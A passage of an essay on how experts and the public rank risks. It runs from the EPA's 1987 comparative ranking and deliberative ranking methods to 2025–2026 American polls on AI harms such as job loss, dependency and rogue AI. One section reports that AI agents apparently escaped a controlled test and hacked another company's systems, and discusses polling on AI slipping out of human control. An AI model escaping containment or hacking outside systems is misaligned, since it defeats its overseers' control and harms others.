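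Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that Sunstein had left out culture. In their account, people form beliefs about danger that fit their picture of a good society. Someone who resents large corporations, for example, may be more willing to believe that a reactor is dangerous than someone who admires private enterprise. They argued that this explains better than Sunstein's theory why individuals differ so much in their fears, why experts disagree with each other, and why political fights over risk are so bitter. If they are right, an expert who overrules the public's fears may correct some factual errors but also detaches the law from people's views of what society should be like. Kahan (2008) calls Sunstein's theory the "irrational weigher" and the cultural theory the "cultural evaluator".

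Sunstein answered that cultural differences in fear themselves result from limited rationality, partly because people are influenced by those around them. Kahan and Slovic (2006) maintained in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews shape experts' assessments as well as the public's, and that nobody committed to democracy can simply dismiss popular perceptions as errors of reasoning.

Slovic's nuclear data partly support both theories. Whether a bad year for nuclear power would kill 100,000 people is a question of fact, and respondents who are wrong about it should want to know. But wanting stricter limits on dangers that people can't avoid is a preference, which a death count can't refute. A score on a risk scale combines factual beliefs with preferences. One way to separate them would be to give people the best available estimates and see whether their rankings change.

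The cultural theory also supports public rankings less than it first seems to, because if people rank risks partly by their vision of society, the average ranking in a divided country may match almost nobody's views. Kahan and his co-authors concede that the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be that cost-benefit analysis keeps the law out of a divisive and illiberal contest over whose vision the state endorses. They leave unsolved the difficult task of designing procedures that are rational and also respect people with different worldviews.

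### The EPA ranks its own problems

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had found the same gap in its own work nearly twenty years earlier. In 1986 its head, Lee Thomas, asked staff to compare the risks of the major environmental problems, reasoning that an agency with limited money should address the worst ones first. About 75 career managers and experts spent roughly nine months comparing 31 problems, and the EPA published their results as *Unfinished Business* (1987).

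Morgenstern (1987), who directed the agency's policy analysis office, describes the work in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. Four groups each ranked all the problems by one kind of harm: cancer, other damage to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" losses such as corroded materials and poor visibility. They counted only the risk that remained with existing controls in place. They deliberately ignored how easy a risk was to reduce, whether people faced it voluntarily, what benefits came with it, and whether the agency had a legal or public mandate to act.

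The staff had to rely on judgement more than they had expected. They had reasonably good data for about 30 hazardous air pollutants, which pointed to a moderately high risk. But hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might belong in the same class, and there was little or no data on them. They might add greatly to the total risk, or scientists might have already studied the worst ones. Morgenstern says that making such judgements with so little data disturbed many of the scientists at first, though by the end they were confident in the broad order of the ranking.

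The 75 specialists, who had access to the agency's data, never combined the four lists into one. No problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four, so any overall ranking would have depended on how much each kind of harm mattered. Morgenstern asks whether people care more about a low risk of birth defects in future generations or a higher rate of stomach illness today, and admits that the agency didn't know. Advocates of public priorities say specialists have no special authority on such questions of values.

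The staff took the public's view from national polls that the Roper Organization ran between 1984 and 1986. Nobody had asked the public to rank the same 31 problems, and the poll items match the staff's categories only roughly. The EPA printed the two rankings side by side in its magazine, with an article by task force member Frederick Allen (EPA, 1987). The table shows some of the items.

| Problem | Public's place out of 15 | EPA staff's judgement |
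|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1 | Medium or low |
| Water pollution | 2 | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health |
| Chemical plant accidents | 3 | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Outdoor air pollution | 4 | High or medium overall |
| Pesticide-treated food | 7 | High or medium overall |
| Indoor air pollution | 10 | High for health |
| Global warming | 15 | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health |

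Even the staff's column differs between summaries. Allen's article places accidental chemical releases among the mixed or lesser risks, while Morgenstern lists them among the relatively high risks that the agency was neglecting.

The agency's effort followed the public's ranking more closely than the staff's. It worked hard on waste sites and underground storage tanks, which the staff judged medium or low risks, and did little about indoor air, radon, the ozone layer or global warming. Morgenstern warned that this wasn't necessarily a mistake. Industrial water pollution may have looked like a small risk because the agency had spent years controlling it, and it might grow again if the work stopped. But he thought this reasoning didn't apply to hazardous waste, where the risk seemed low even though the agency had no long history of spending on it.

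Allen's simplest explanation for the gap was that the public knew less. He also repeated the psychologists' finding that people overestimate dramatic, well-publicized causes of death and underestimate familiar ones that kill one person at a time. Finally, he said the two groups were answering different questions, with experts thinking about society as a whole and lay people about themselves.

The waste figures don't fit that last explanation very well. In Roper's polls, 76 per cent of people called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, but only 36 per cent knew of toxic waste problems in their own community and 16 per cent thought such waste was close enough to home to threaten their health. Most of those who called it serious were evidently not worried about themselves. They may have overestimated how many Americans lived near a dump, or thought it wrong that anyone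 should have to. Peter Sandman, quoted in the same issue of the magazine, thought Americans nearly agreed that pollution is morally wrong as well as harmful, which is roughly what the cultural theory would predict.

Another reason the experts ranked waste low was that they added up harm across the country. They agreed that some sites posed very serious risks, but few people lived near them. Critics of public rankings worry that a majority will overlook harms to a small group, but in this case the experts gave such harms little weight by using national totals, while the public ranked them first. Allen asked whether danger to a relative few could justify a generous share of the agency's resources, and answered that it might or might not.

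Global warming is a better argument for listening to specialists. The public ranked it last out of 15 risks. Allen thought this was because its effects lay far in the future and beyond ordinary experience, its causes were diffuse, and few people had heard much about it. He expected concern to rise as more people learned about it. An agency that waited for polls to show public concern would have started late on a problem its own staff had already identified.

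### What changed afterwards

William Reilly, who took over the EPA in 1989, wanted science to count for more. He asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the 1987 rankings, and a committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers did so over twelve public meetings. *Reducing Risk* (1990) contains the committee's ten recommendations. The main one was to target the best opportunities for reducing risk, which is closer to ranking by avertable harm than the 1987 approach was. The committee also wanted the agency to use these priorities in its planning and budget, and to take damage to ecosystems as seriously as damage to health. The ninth recommendation was to improve the public's understanding of risk, but none of the ten was to ask the public what it values.

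Reilly made his case to a wider audience in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991). He recalled a senator's advice not to let the agency become "transported by middle-class enthusiasms", and hoped to make risk assessment part of every citizen's common sense. He claimed that the newly strengthened Clean Air Act reflected the board's ranking of health risks and that the principle of reducing risk already guided budget decisions. A voluntary programme aimed to cut emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by the end of 1992 and by half by the end of 1995.

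This is weak evidence that the rankings changed anything. Outdoor air pollution ranked near the top of both the experts' list and the public's, so Congress could have strengthened the Clean Air Act to satisfy either group. The lists disagreed about waste sites and indoor air, so a shift in spending from the first to the second would be better evidence of influence. Reilly gives no figures for such a shift, and he writes that the agency had no intention of relaxing its enforcement of existing laws.

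Those laws were a large part of the obstacle. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that the EPA drew its authority from a dozen or so statutes with different philosophies and standards, and so had little flexibility to set priorities across them by risk. Terry Davies of the Conservation Foundation, writing in the 1987 issue, thought the problem was self-reinforcing. Because Congress distrusted the agency, it wrote ever more detailed laws, which the agency couldn't carry out, and Congress then trusted it even less.

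Other people used the rankings in ways their makers may not have intended. Louisiana State University's law school calls *Unfinished Business* a pivotal report, and says that people who wanted every environmental rule to pass a cost-benefit test later used it as "a cudgel". Critics objected to the whole approach in *Worst Things First?*, a 1995 collection edited by Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding. In it, the biologist Barry Commoner argued for preventing pollution at its source, and the sociologist Robert Bullard argued for paying attention to the communities that bore an unequal share of it. A national ranking of total risk can hide that inequality, as it did with the waste sites.

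### Giving the public the experts' figures

Baruch Fischhoff, who had worked with Slovic on the 30 hazards, and other researchers at Carnegie Mellon University thought a better procedure might involve the public without giving up the analysis. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) criticized earlier exercises for describing risks in widely varying terms, using materials that made comparison hard, and not checking whether the rankings were valid or whether another group would reproduce them.

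In their method, specialists first decide what counts as one risk. They then choose the attributes used to describe every risk and write a summary sheet for each risk in a standard format. Besides expected deaths, the attributes include how many people a single event could kill, how well scientists understand the danger and how much people can control their own exposure. These are similar to the characteristics that had predicted lay judgements in Slovic's work. To test the method, the researchers invented a middle school in a town called Centerville and wrote sheets on 22 risks to its pupils. They also gave participants a large chart that ranked all 22 risks separately on each attribute, so that someone who cared mainly about deaths, or mainly about control, could quickly see how the risks ranked on that basis.

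Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks alone, before others can influence her. The group then meets, compares rankings, argues about the differences and tries to agree on a joint order. Afterwards each person ranks the risks again in private. If these rankings have moved towards the group's, the discussion probably persuaded people; otherwise, some members may have accepted the joint order without agreeing with it.

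The researchers also obtained each ranking in two ways. In the holistic procedure, a participant sorts the risks by hand, judging each as a whole. In the multiattribute procedure, she says how much each attribute matters to her, and the researchers calculate the ranking from those weights. Suppose she gives deaths a weight of 0.7 and lack of control 0.3. If a bus crash scores 0.8 on deaths and 0.5 on lack of control, its total is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. A gas leak that scores 0.4 and 1.0 gets 0.58, so it ranks lower. If she put the gas leak above the bus crash when sorting by hand, either the weights don't capture what she cares about or she lost track of something on the sheets.

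A standard measure of how well two such orders match is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in place) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of risks. ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of four risks differ only in the order of the top two, the squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

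*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports a test of the method with 218 risk managers. The researchers describe the consistency between the two procedures as "reasonably high", for both individuals and groups, and take this as a sign that both procedures measure some underlying idea of riskiness. But risk managers compare dangers professionally and may find the summary sheets much easier to use than lay people would. Lay people can take part, since other researchers have used the method to find out which homeland security threats concern members of the public, but the 2001 study doesn't show how consistent their rankings would be.

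Consistency also doesn't make a ranking correct, since everyone who works from the same sheets shares any mistake in them. The method is more useful for the argument between Sunstein and Kahan. If a participant has the death estimates in front of her and still puts a less deadly risk first because children can't avoid it, she knows the numbers and is making a judgement about what matters. The middle position between experts and the public gives that judgement to the public.

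The US Department of Homeland Security found another limit of ranking when it had to compare very different threats and hazards, including the spread of diseases and pests. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* explains that the department's analysts considered the Carnegie Mellon method but saw that an ordinal ranking doesn't show how large each risk is, or how much larger one is than the next. They also didn't have time for the more elaborate multiattribute techniques. Slovic's scoring from a base of 10 would have recorded only how large people perceive those differences to be.

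### What an AI developer could borrow

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic could compare its risks with the effort it spends on them, as the EPA did, at fairly low cost. It would list the risks, have specialists rank them separately for each kind of harm, and record how many staff and evaluations it devotes to each risk. Morgenstern suspected that the first steps on a neglected problem, such as research and public education, are usually the most cost-effective. If that holds for AI, a first serious evaluation of manipulation may be worth more than another refinement of a biology test. He had no analysis to support this, so a developer would have to check it case by case.

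The company should also avoid mistaking a controlled risk for a small one. If its biological safeguards work, the remaining danger may look slight, and a survey that ranks risks by remaining danger would place it low. Moving the biosecurity staff to other work would then weaken the safeguards that kept the danger low. The EPA's rankings could inform decisions to increase protection, but not to reduce it. A developer would also need to estimate how bad each risk would become without its present protections.

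Summary sheets would also work for AI risks, though they would contain less information. Slovic could find death estimates for 25 of his 30 hazards, and the EPA's staff thought even their cancer data were weak. For many AI risks, the sheet would give a wide range, or specialists' reasons instead of a number. Respondents could still use it to say how they feel about irreversible harms, or harms to people who never chose to use the product.

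Who writes the sheets matters more at an AI company than it did at the EPA. The EPA's managers had programmes to protect, and Morgenstern says the project was less threatening to them because it left out the question of how controllable each risk was. A developer's staff, unlike the EPA's, would be describing the dangers of products their employer sells, so an outside body should write the sheets, or at least have the right to correct them. The National Academies say that Americans trusted the airlines and their regulators more than the chemical industry and its regulators, so involving a broad range of participants was more of a practical necessity for decisions about chemicals. By that reasoning, the less people trust AI companies, the less a company can rely on a ranking it produced by itself.

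The largest difference between the EPA and AI companies is who already had power over their priorities. Congress wrote the public's concerns into law and funded work on them, so Reilly was asking for scientists to have more influence over an agency that public concern already steered. In an AI company, specialists and managers choose most of the priorities, and the public has no comparable influence over the budget except through the few laws that cover AI risks. Reilly's complaint that public opinion had displaced expert judgement therefore doesn't apply to AI companies. The EPA's best excuse for a gap between its ranking and its work was that it depended on Congress, but a developer that finds such a gap can usually move its staff without waiting for a legislature.

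## What the public ranks highest, and how far the answer depends on the question

The EPA's staff had to learn what Americans feared in 1987 from polls that other people had designed for other purposes. An AI developer can commission its own polls. Anthropic (2026) has published the first results of the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. The polling firm YouGov ran the survey on its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025.

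YouGov filled quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity in every state, then weighted the answers to match the national population. With so many respondents, the margin of error for a national figure is about 0.6 percentage points. But a large sample reduces random error, not the bias of an online panel.

### Job loss first, rogue AI last

Respondents flagged which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were about each on a five-point scale. Job loss worried 64 per cent, cognitive dependency 56 per cent and misinformation 52 per cent. Cognitive dependency is a form of overreliance in which people lose the ability to think for themselves. No other harm worried a majority. AI "going rogue" came last at 27 per cent, behind criminal use, surveillance and terrorism, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and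 their independent thinking to AI*.

Job loss and dependency were also among the top fears when Anthropic interviewed 81,000 users of its model Claude, so their high rankings don't depend entirely on the wording of the list.

Job loss came first among both Democrats (67 per cent) and Republicans (62 per cent), and in every state, from Mississippi at 57 per cent to Iowa at 71. Parties and states therefore agreed on the top risk, whereas Kahan's cultural theory suggests that a divided country might produce an average ranking that matches almost nobody's views. Ignorance alone doesn't seem to explain the fear, since people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less. Anthropic points out that the postgraduates' work overlaps more with what AI can do.

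The fear of dependency is harder to interpret. Anthropic also asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Only about a fifth of the 56 per cent who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of the 44 per cent who didn't worry. So about 11 per cent of Americans (0.56 × 1/5) were worried and expected significant disruption, while about 15 per cent (0.44 × 1/3) expected it but weren't worried, which means that most of the people who expected significant disruption were not worried about dependency.

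Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly anticipatory, but the disruption question doesn't quite measure what people fear. A programmer who loses an AI tool for a day is disrupted without having forgotten how to think, and a teacher who never uses AI would feel no disruption even if her pupils could no longer write a paragraph without it. The Decoder reports that concern was highest among people who work in education or in arts and design (61 per cent) and lowest among construction workers (39 per cent). In Anthropic's earlier interviews, educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average user to say they had seen thinking skills decline at first hand, so some of this worry may come from watching other people.

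### Counting mild worry

Anthropic counted respondents as worried if they chose any of the top four of five answers, from "somewhat worried" up. Someone slightly uneasy about misinformation therefore counts as much as someone very worried about it. Under a stricter cutoff, such as the top two answers, no share would rise, and some could fall more than others.

Rogue AI's share therefore can't exceed 27 per cent under any stricter cut. It could overtake job loss only if fewer than 27 per cent of respondents put job loss in the upper boxes, which means that more than 37 of the 64 points for job loss would have to come from milder worry. Job loss would have to be mostly a mild fear and rogue AI mostly a severe one. Harms with closer shares could swap places more easily. Suppose 52 per cent of respondents worry about one harm and 45 per cent about another. If half of the first group and two thirds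 of the second are in the top two boxes, the shares become 26 and 30 per cent, and the order reverses.

A similar reversal appears in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gives the full spread of answers from a panel designed to represent American adults. Between 16 June and 19 July 2026, the center asked 1,320 people what effect AI would have on six areas over the next ten years.

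| Area | Somewhat or very negative | Very negative |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 45% |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 40% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 32% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 28% |
| Environmental protection and sustainability | 48% | 31% |
| Education and skills | 40% | 25% |

The environment ranks below news accuracy in the first column and above it in the second, where it is also within a point of jobs. Subtracting the share who expect a negative effect from the share who expect a positive one gives −39 for news accuracy and −33 for the environment, so news accuracy again looks worse. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the two areas are best described as tied. Privacy, children's safety and jobs hold the top three places in both columns.

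Counting everyone who is at least "somewhat worried" can also hide disagreement between groups. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026. That 24-point gap between the parties is far wider than the 5-point gap on job loss in Anthropic's survey. The questions and dates differ, so the parties may really have moved apart. But Anthropic says the disagreement it found was mostly about the intensity of people's views, which such a count leaves out.

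### Another list, another winner

Job loss came first on Anthropic's list but third on Annenberg's, behind privacy and children's safety. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), which polled 1,601 adults in California in the summer of 2025, found that the most widespread concerns were privacy, spam, misinformation and cybersecurity. People can choose spam only if researchers put it on the list, and it would seem an odd priority for a company that also worries about engineered pathogens.

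Some of these differences come from what a question asks people to imagine. In Annenberg's February and March survey, 29 per cent of adults worried that AI might cost them their own job or some of their hours. Since 30 per cent of the sample wasn't working, that is about 41 per cent of those who were. When Annenberg asked in the summer about employment in general, 58 per cent expected AI to be bad for it. The contrast is strongest among people aged 65 and over. Only 8 per cent of them worried about their own work, but half expected harm to jobs. Similarly, some Americans told Roper's pollsters in the 1980s that chemical waste was a most serious problem although none of it was near their homes. A developer would be mistaken to read 64 per cent as the share of people who expect to be out of work, or to dismiss it as self-interest.

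Chapman University's annual survey of American fears shows how adding items can change a headline. Researchers ask people how afraid they are of a long list of things, from corrupt officials to influenza, and rank the fears by the share who say "afraid" or "very afraid". Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that in 2026 AI harming the political process came third, with 51.9 per cent, and AI hurting the economy seventh, with 49.7 per cent. The headline suggests that fear of AI had surged.

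But the researchers had not offered people those choices before. Popular Science calls 2026 the first year with questions about AI, which isn't quite right, because Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) already listed AI replacing people in the workforce. The share of people who feared this was 46.8 per cent in 2024 and 49.2 per cent in 2025. The new choices ranked high in 2026, while AI replacing workers was still outside the top ten, although in the top 25, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*.

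An item's rank also depends on how the other items score. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), the tenth most common fear was government tracking of personal data, at 52.7 per cent. A score of 51.9 per cent would have missed the top ten that year, but it was enough for third place in 2026 because several other fears had become less common. Fear of corrupt officials, for example, fell from 69.1 to 61.1 per cent, and fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill fell from 58.9 to 51.8. The margin of error was 3.79 points, so third and tenth place were too close to separate.

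AI ranks lower still when people compare it with other problems in general terms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. That ranking could help a government decide how much attention to give AI, but it is little help to a developer, which has to choose among AI risks.

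### Heavy users, liability and trust

About 6 per cent of Americans in Anthropic's survey used AI every day for both work and personal purposes. They were less worried than the public about each of the 20 harms. Among those who used AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried about job loss and 46 per cent about dependency, compared with 70 per cent and 62 per cent of those who never used it.

Anthropic suggests that heavy users' views may show where public opinion is heading as more people adopt AI. Heavy users may equally be people who liked technology to begin with. Nearly two thirds call themselves early adopters, compared with 30 per cent of the public, and they tend to be young, male, urban and college-educated. A single survey can't show whether using AI made them less worried or whether they were less worried before they started.

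In Annenberg's figures, 57 per cent of heavy AI users expected AI to be bad for employment, as did 59 per cent of light users and 58 per cent of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But 26 per cent of heavy users expected a very negative effect, compared with 32 per cent of light users and 41 per cent of those who hadn't used it. People who use AI more seem to share the expectation of harm but think it will be milder.

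A company that polled only its own customers would therefore underestimate how strongly the public feels, but it would get a roughly accurate picture of public views on regulation. Anthropic found that 74 per cent of the heaviest users wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71 per cent of everyone surveyed, and that the two groups had nearly the same preferences across eight policy areas. Privacy and child safety were the only areas where a majority wanted the government to do more than a minimum.

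When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, and let people choose up to three answers, 47 per cent chose making AI companies legally liable for harm. Another 44 per cent chose putting safety ahead of growth, 29 per cent chose independent watchdogs with real power, and 27 per cent chose slowing development for safety. These answers concern who should control the companies and reveal little about which risk a company should work on first. Someone can want firms held liable for harm without having a view on whether they should test for manipulation before hacking, though liability would give firms a reason to work out which to test for first.

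In the survey, 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution. The figure was 19 per cent for state and local governments, 20 per cent each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43 per cent for independent experts. Anthropic published these results although they reflect badly on its industry.

The 43 per cent figure does not fully support either side of the argument over public priorities. Americans who rank the risks differently from specialists may still prefer specialists to make the decisions, so their ranking does not by itself show that they want to set the agenda. But the experts they favour are independent ones, and even those fell short of a majority. The staff who now choose a developer's evaluations work for the institution people trust least.

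### Is rogue AI now the first fear?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned, warning that AI might wipe out humanity. The polls that followed found widespread concern. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 people on 24 to 28 September, and about 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, Boston 25 News reported. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

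The questions behind these results and Anthropic's 27 per cent were too different to support the conclusion that rogue AI rose from the bottom of the list to the top in ten months.

| Poll | What people had to do | AI escaping control | A rival concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Flag and rate harms on a list of 20 | 27% worried | 64% worried about job loss |
| AP-NORC, September 2026, in Boston 25 News | Rate the importance of goals for the government | About 80% | About 80% for protecting workers |
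| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Say how concerned they are about human survival | 73% | None offered |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Choose the greater of two concerns | 33% | 52% for humans using AI to do harm |

Importance ratings don't make respondents choose between priorities. People who call human control very important can say the same about the workforce, the environment and the economy, and in the AP-NORC poll most of them did. Respondents rated protecting workers about as highly as human control, so jobs had not dropped in priority.

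A goal is also different from a fear. People can think their house is very unlikely to burn down and still think it very important that the fire brigade prevents it. Similarly, someone who didn't flag rogue AI in Anthropic's survey because it seemed remote could tell AP-NORC a year later that the government must keep AI under control, without having changed her mind.

"Human control" can also mean keeping a person involved in ordinary decisions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let an unsupervised AI system decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Roughly half, depending on the decision, would keep AI out entirely. Someone who wants a person to read their loan application would probably answer "very important" to AP-NORC's question, and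 that answer would be counted with those of people who fear extinction.

Quinnipiac asked about survival directly, so its 73 per cent is harder to explain away. Still, nearly half of those people were only "somewhat" concerned, and 38 per cent of all adults were very concerned. When Quinnipiac made people choose, more were concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52 per cent) than about autonomous agents doing so (33 per cent), the same order Anthropic found. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that, two months earlier, voters leaned towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control when asked which worried them more.

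High figures for loss of control also predate the summer's incidents. Trippenbach and colleagues reported in November 2025 that concern about such scenarios was steady at about 60 per cent in various polls. Anthropic collected the responses behind its 27 per cent figure at almost the same time. Most of the gap between 27 and 73 per cent therefore seems to come from asking people about one danger alone instead of letting them choose it from a list of twenty. The rest may reflect a real increase in concern since 2025, or the difference between asking about losing control of AI and asking about dying from it.

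Boston 25 News interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose first concern is losing his job to driverless trucks that run day and night on the interstate. He also brings up *The Terminator*, and says he doesn't know where AI will end up and can't do anything to control it. A poll could count him as worried about jobs or about rogue machines, depending on the question.

### The same question twice

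Pollsters measure change better when they repeat a question word for word. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August 2026 to 39 per cent in September, the highest since Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos began asking in March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* gives a margin of error of 3 points for the September poll. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points, so the 3-point rise could easily be chance.

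Opinion about jobs moved much more, and earlier. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), while the share who expected more jobs fell from 13 to 7 per cent. A 14-point rise is too large to be chance in an ordinary national poll. But Quinnipiac found little change between that March and the end of September on the broader question of whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 per cent said more harm, so many Americans had evidently made up their minds before the summer's incidents.

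Annenberg's researchers surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and questioned 1,241 of them again in June and July, so a change in the average couldn't come from a different mix of people. Over those four months, which brought heavy news about AI, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 per cent. The average change within individuals was −1.4 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5.1 to +2.3, so the researchers couldn't distinguish it from no change. By contrast, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 12.5 points within individuals, with an interval from 9.0 to 16.1. The second round ended two months before the September polls, so its results can't reflect later news.

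Longer trends are mixed. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that more Americans than in past years think AI does more harm than good, and more expect it to reduce the number of jobs. But the share of voters who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years, to around four in ten, according to an article from the Foundation for American Innovation. Feeling worried and expecting harm are separate questions, since people can get used to a danger and still think it is just as serious.

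Nearly all of this evidence is American, and other countries may differ both in how many people fear AI and in which groups fear it most. In an online poll of 1,800 Russian adults on 3 to 6 November 2026, 59 per cent thought fears of AI slipping out of human control were justified and 31 per cent thought them exaggerated, according to the detailed figures in Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). The share who thought the fears justified rose with age, from 49 per cent of those under 30 to 68 per cent of those over 60. In the AP-NORC poll, younger Americans were more likely to be concerned about the speed of AI's development. The two questions were different, but a developer would be unwise to assume that a national ranking describes its users abroad.

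### Headlines, messages and a lecture

If a few news stories can change which AI risks people fear most, a public ranking may reflect little more than recent news coverage. Critics of the big AI companies say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits the companies.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three online experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. One group of participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a fourth read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New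 York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely these were and how large their impact would be.

Reading about catastrophe made people think AI modestly more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms mostly didn't fall at the same time, contrary to what the critics' argument implies. In the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and the third and largest experiment didn't reproduce it.

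Their result is more reassuring about people's attitudes than about budgets. Participants could raise their rating of one risk without lowering another, but a safety team has to divide limited resources among risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human, similarly notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples matched the population less closely than a good national poll would.

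The participants' ratings may matter more here than the effect of the headlines. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of both about the same. So the public seems to rank catastrophe low because people doubt it will happen. If specialists estimated likelihood and the public judged only severity, most of the reason for putting rogue AI last would disappear.

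The equal ratings don't support many further conclusions. AI killing most of the human race would surely be worse than a biased hiring program, yet both can score 9 on a scale that stops at 10. To weight different harms, the public would need a scale with no upper limit, like Slovic's.

Campaigners care more about what makes people act than about how people rate risks. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to press for stronger regulation, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and take more interest in dangers they can relate to their own lives. They also note that internet searches about AI regulation stayed near zero until August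 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation is that a vivid story makes a danger seem common whether or not it is. If they are right, public concern is an unreliable measure of harm. They recommend using such stories to win support for rules against catastrophic risks as well. If campaigners follow that advice, the next survey will partly measure how well their campaigns worked. The test also predates the incidents of 2026, which may have given people the concrete example of rogue AI that they had lacked.

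Longer exposure to an argument can move people further, at least with a sympathetic audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes answering audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if its developers carried on largely unimpeded.

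The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 per cent band to the 60 to 80 per cent band, but 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answers, and the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and this group's confidence in its answers also increased the most. Two of the ten people who called themselves experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

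The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book about extinction. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same sentence. There was no control group, and Soares was one of the two people who reported the results. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some of the audience may have felt pressure to give a higher number after listening to him.

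The newcomers are nevertheless the people in that room most like ordinary citizens on a deliberating panel. After an hour, most of them had moved toward the speaker's view, none had moved away from it, and they were more confident in their views. A company that convened such a panel could probably influence its ranking by choosing who spoke first. It could measure that influence by giving two panels the same evidence, with a different specialist speaking first at each, and comparing their rankings.

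## What experts rank highest, and where they agree with the public

The MIT Delphi study asked 272 experts about 24 separate AI risks. Earlier surveys had mostly asked how dangerous AI is as a whole, which is little help to a developer deciding what to work on first. The experts were anonymous to each other, which made them less likely to sway one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

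### Twenty-four risks on a five-point scale

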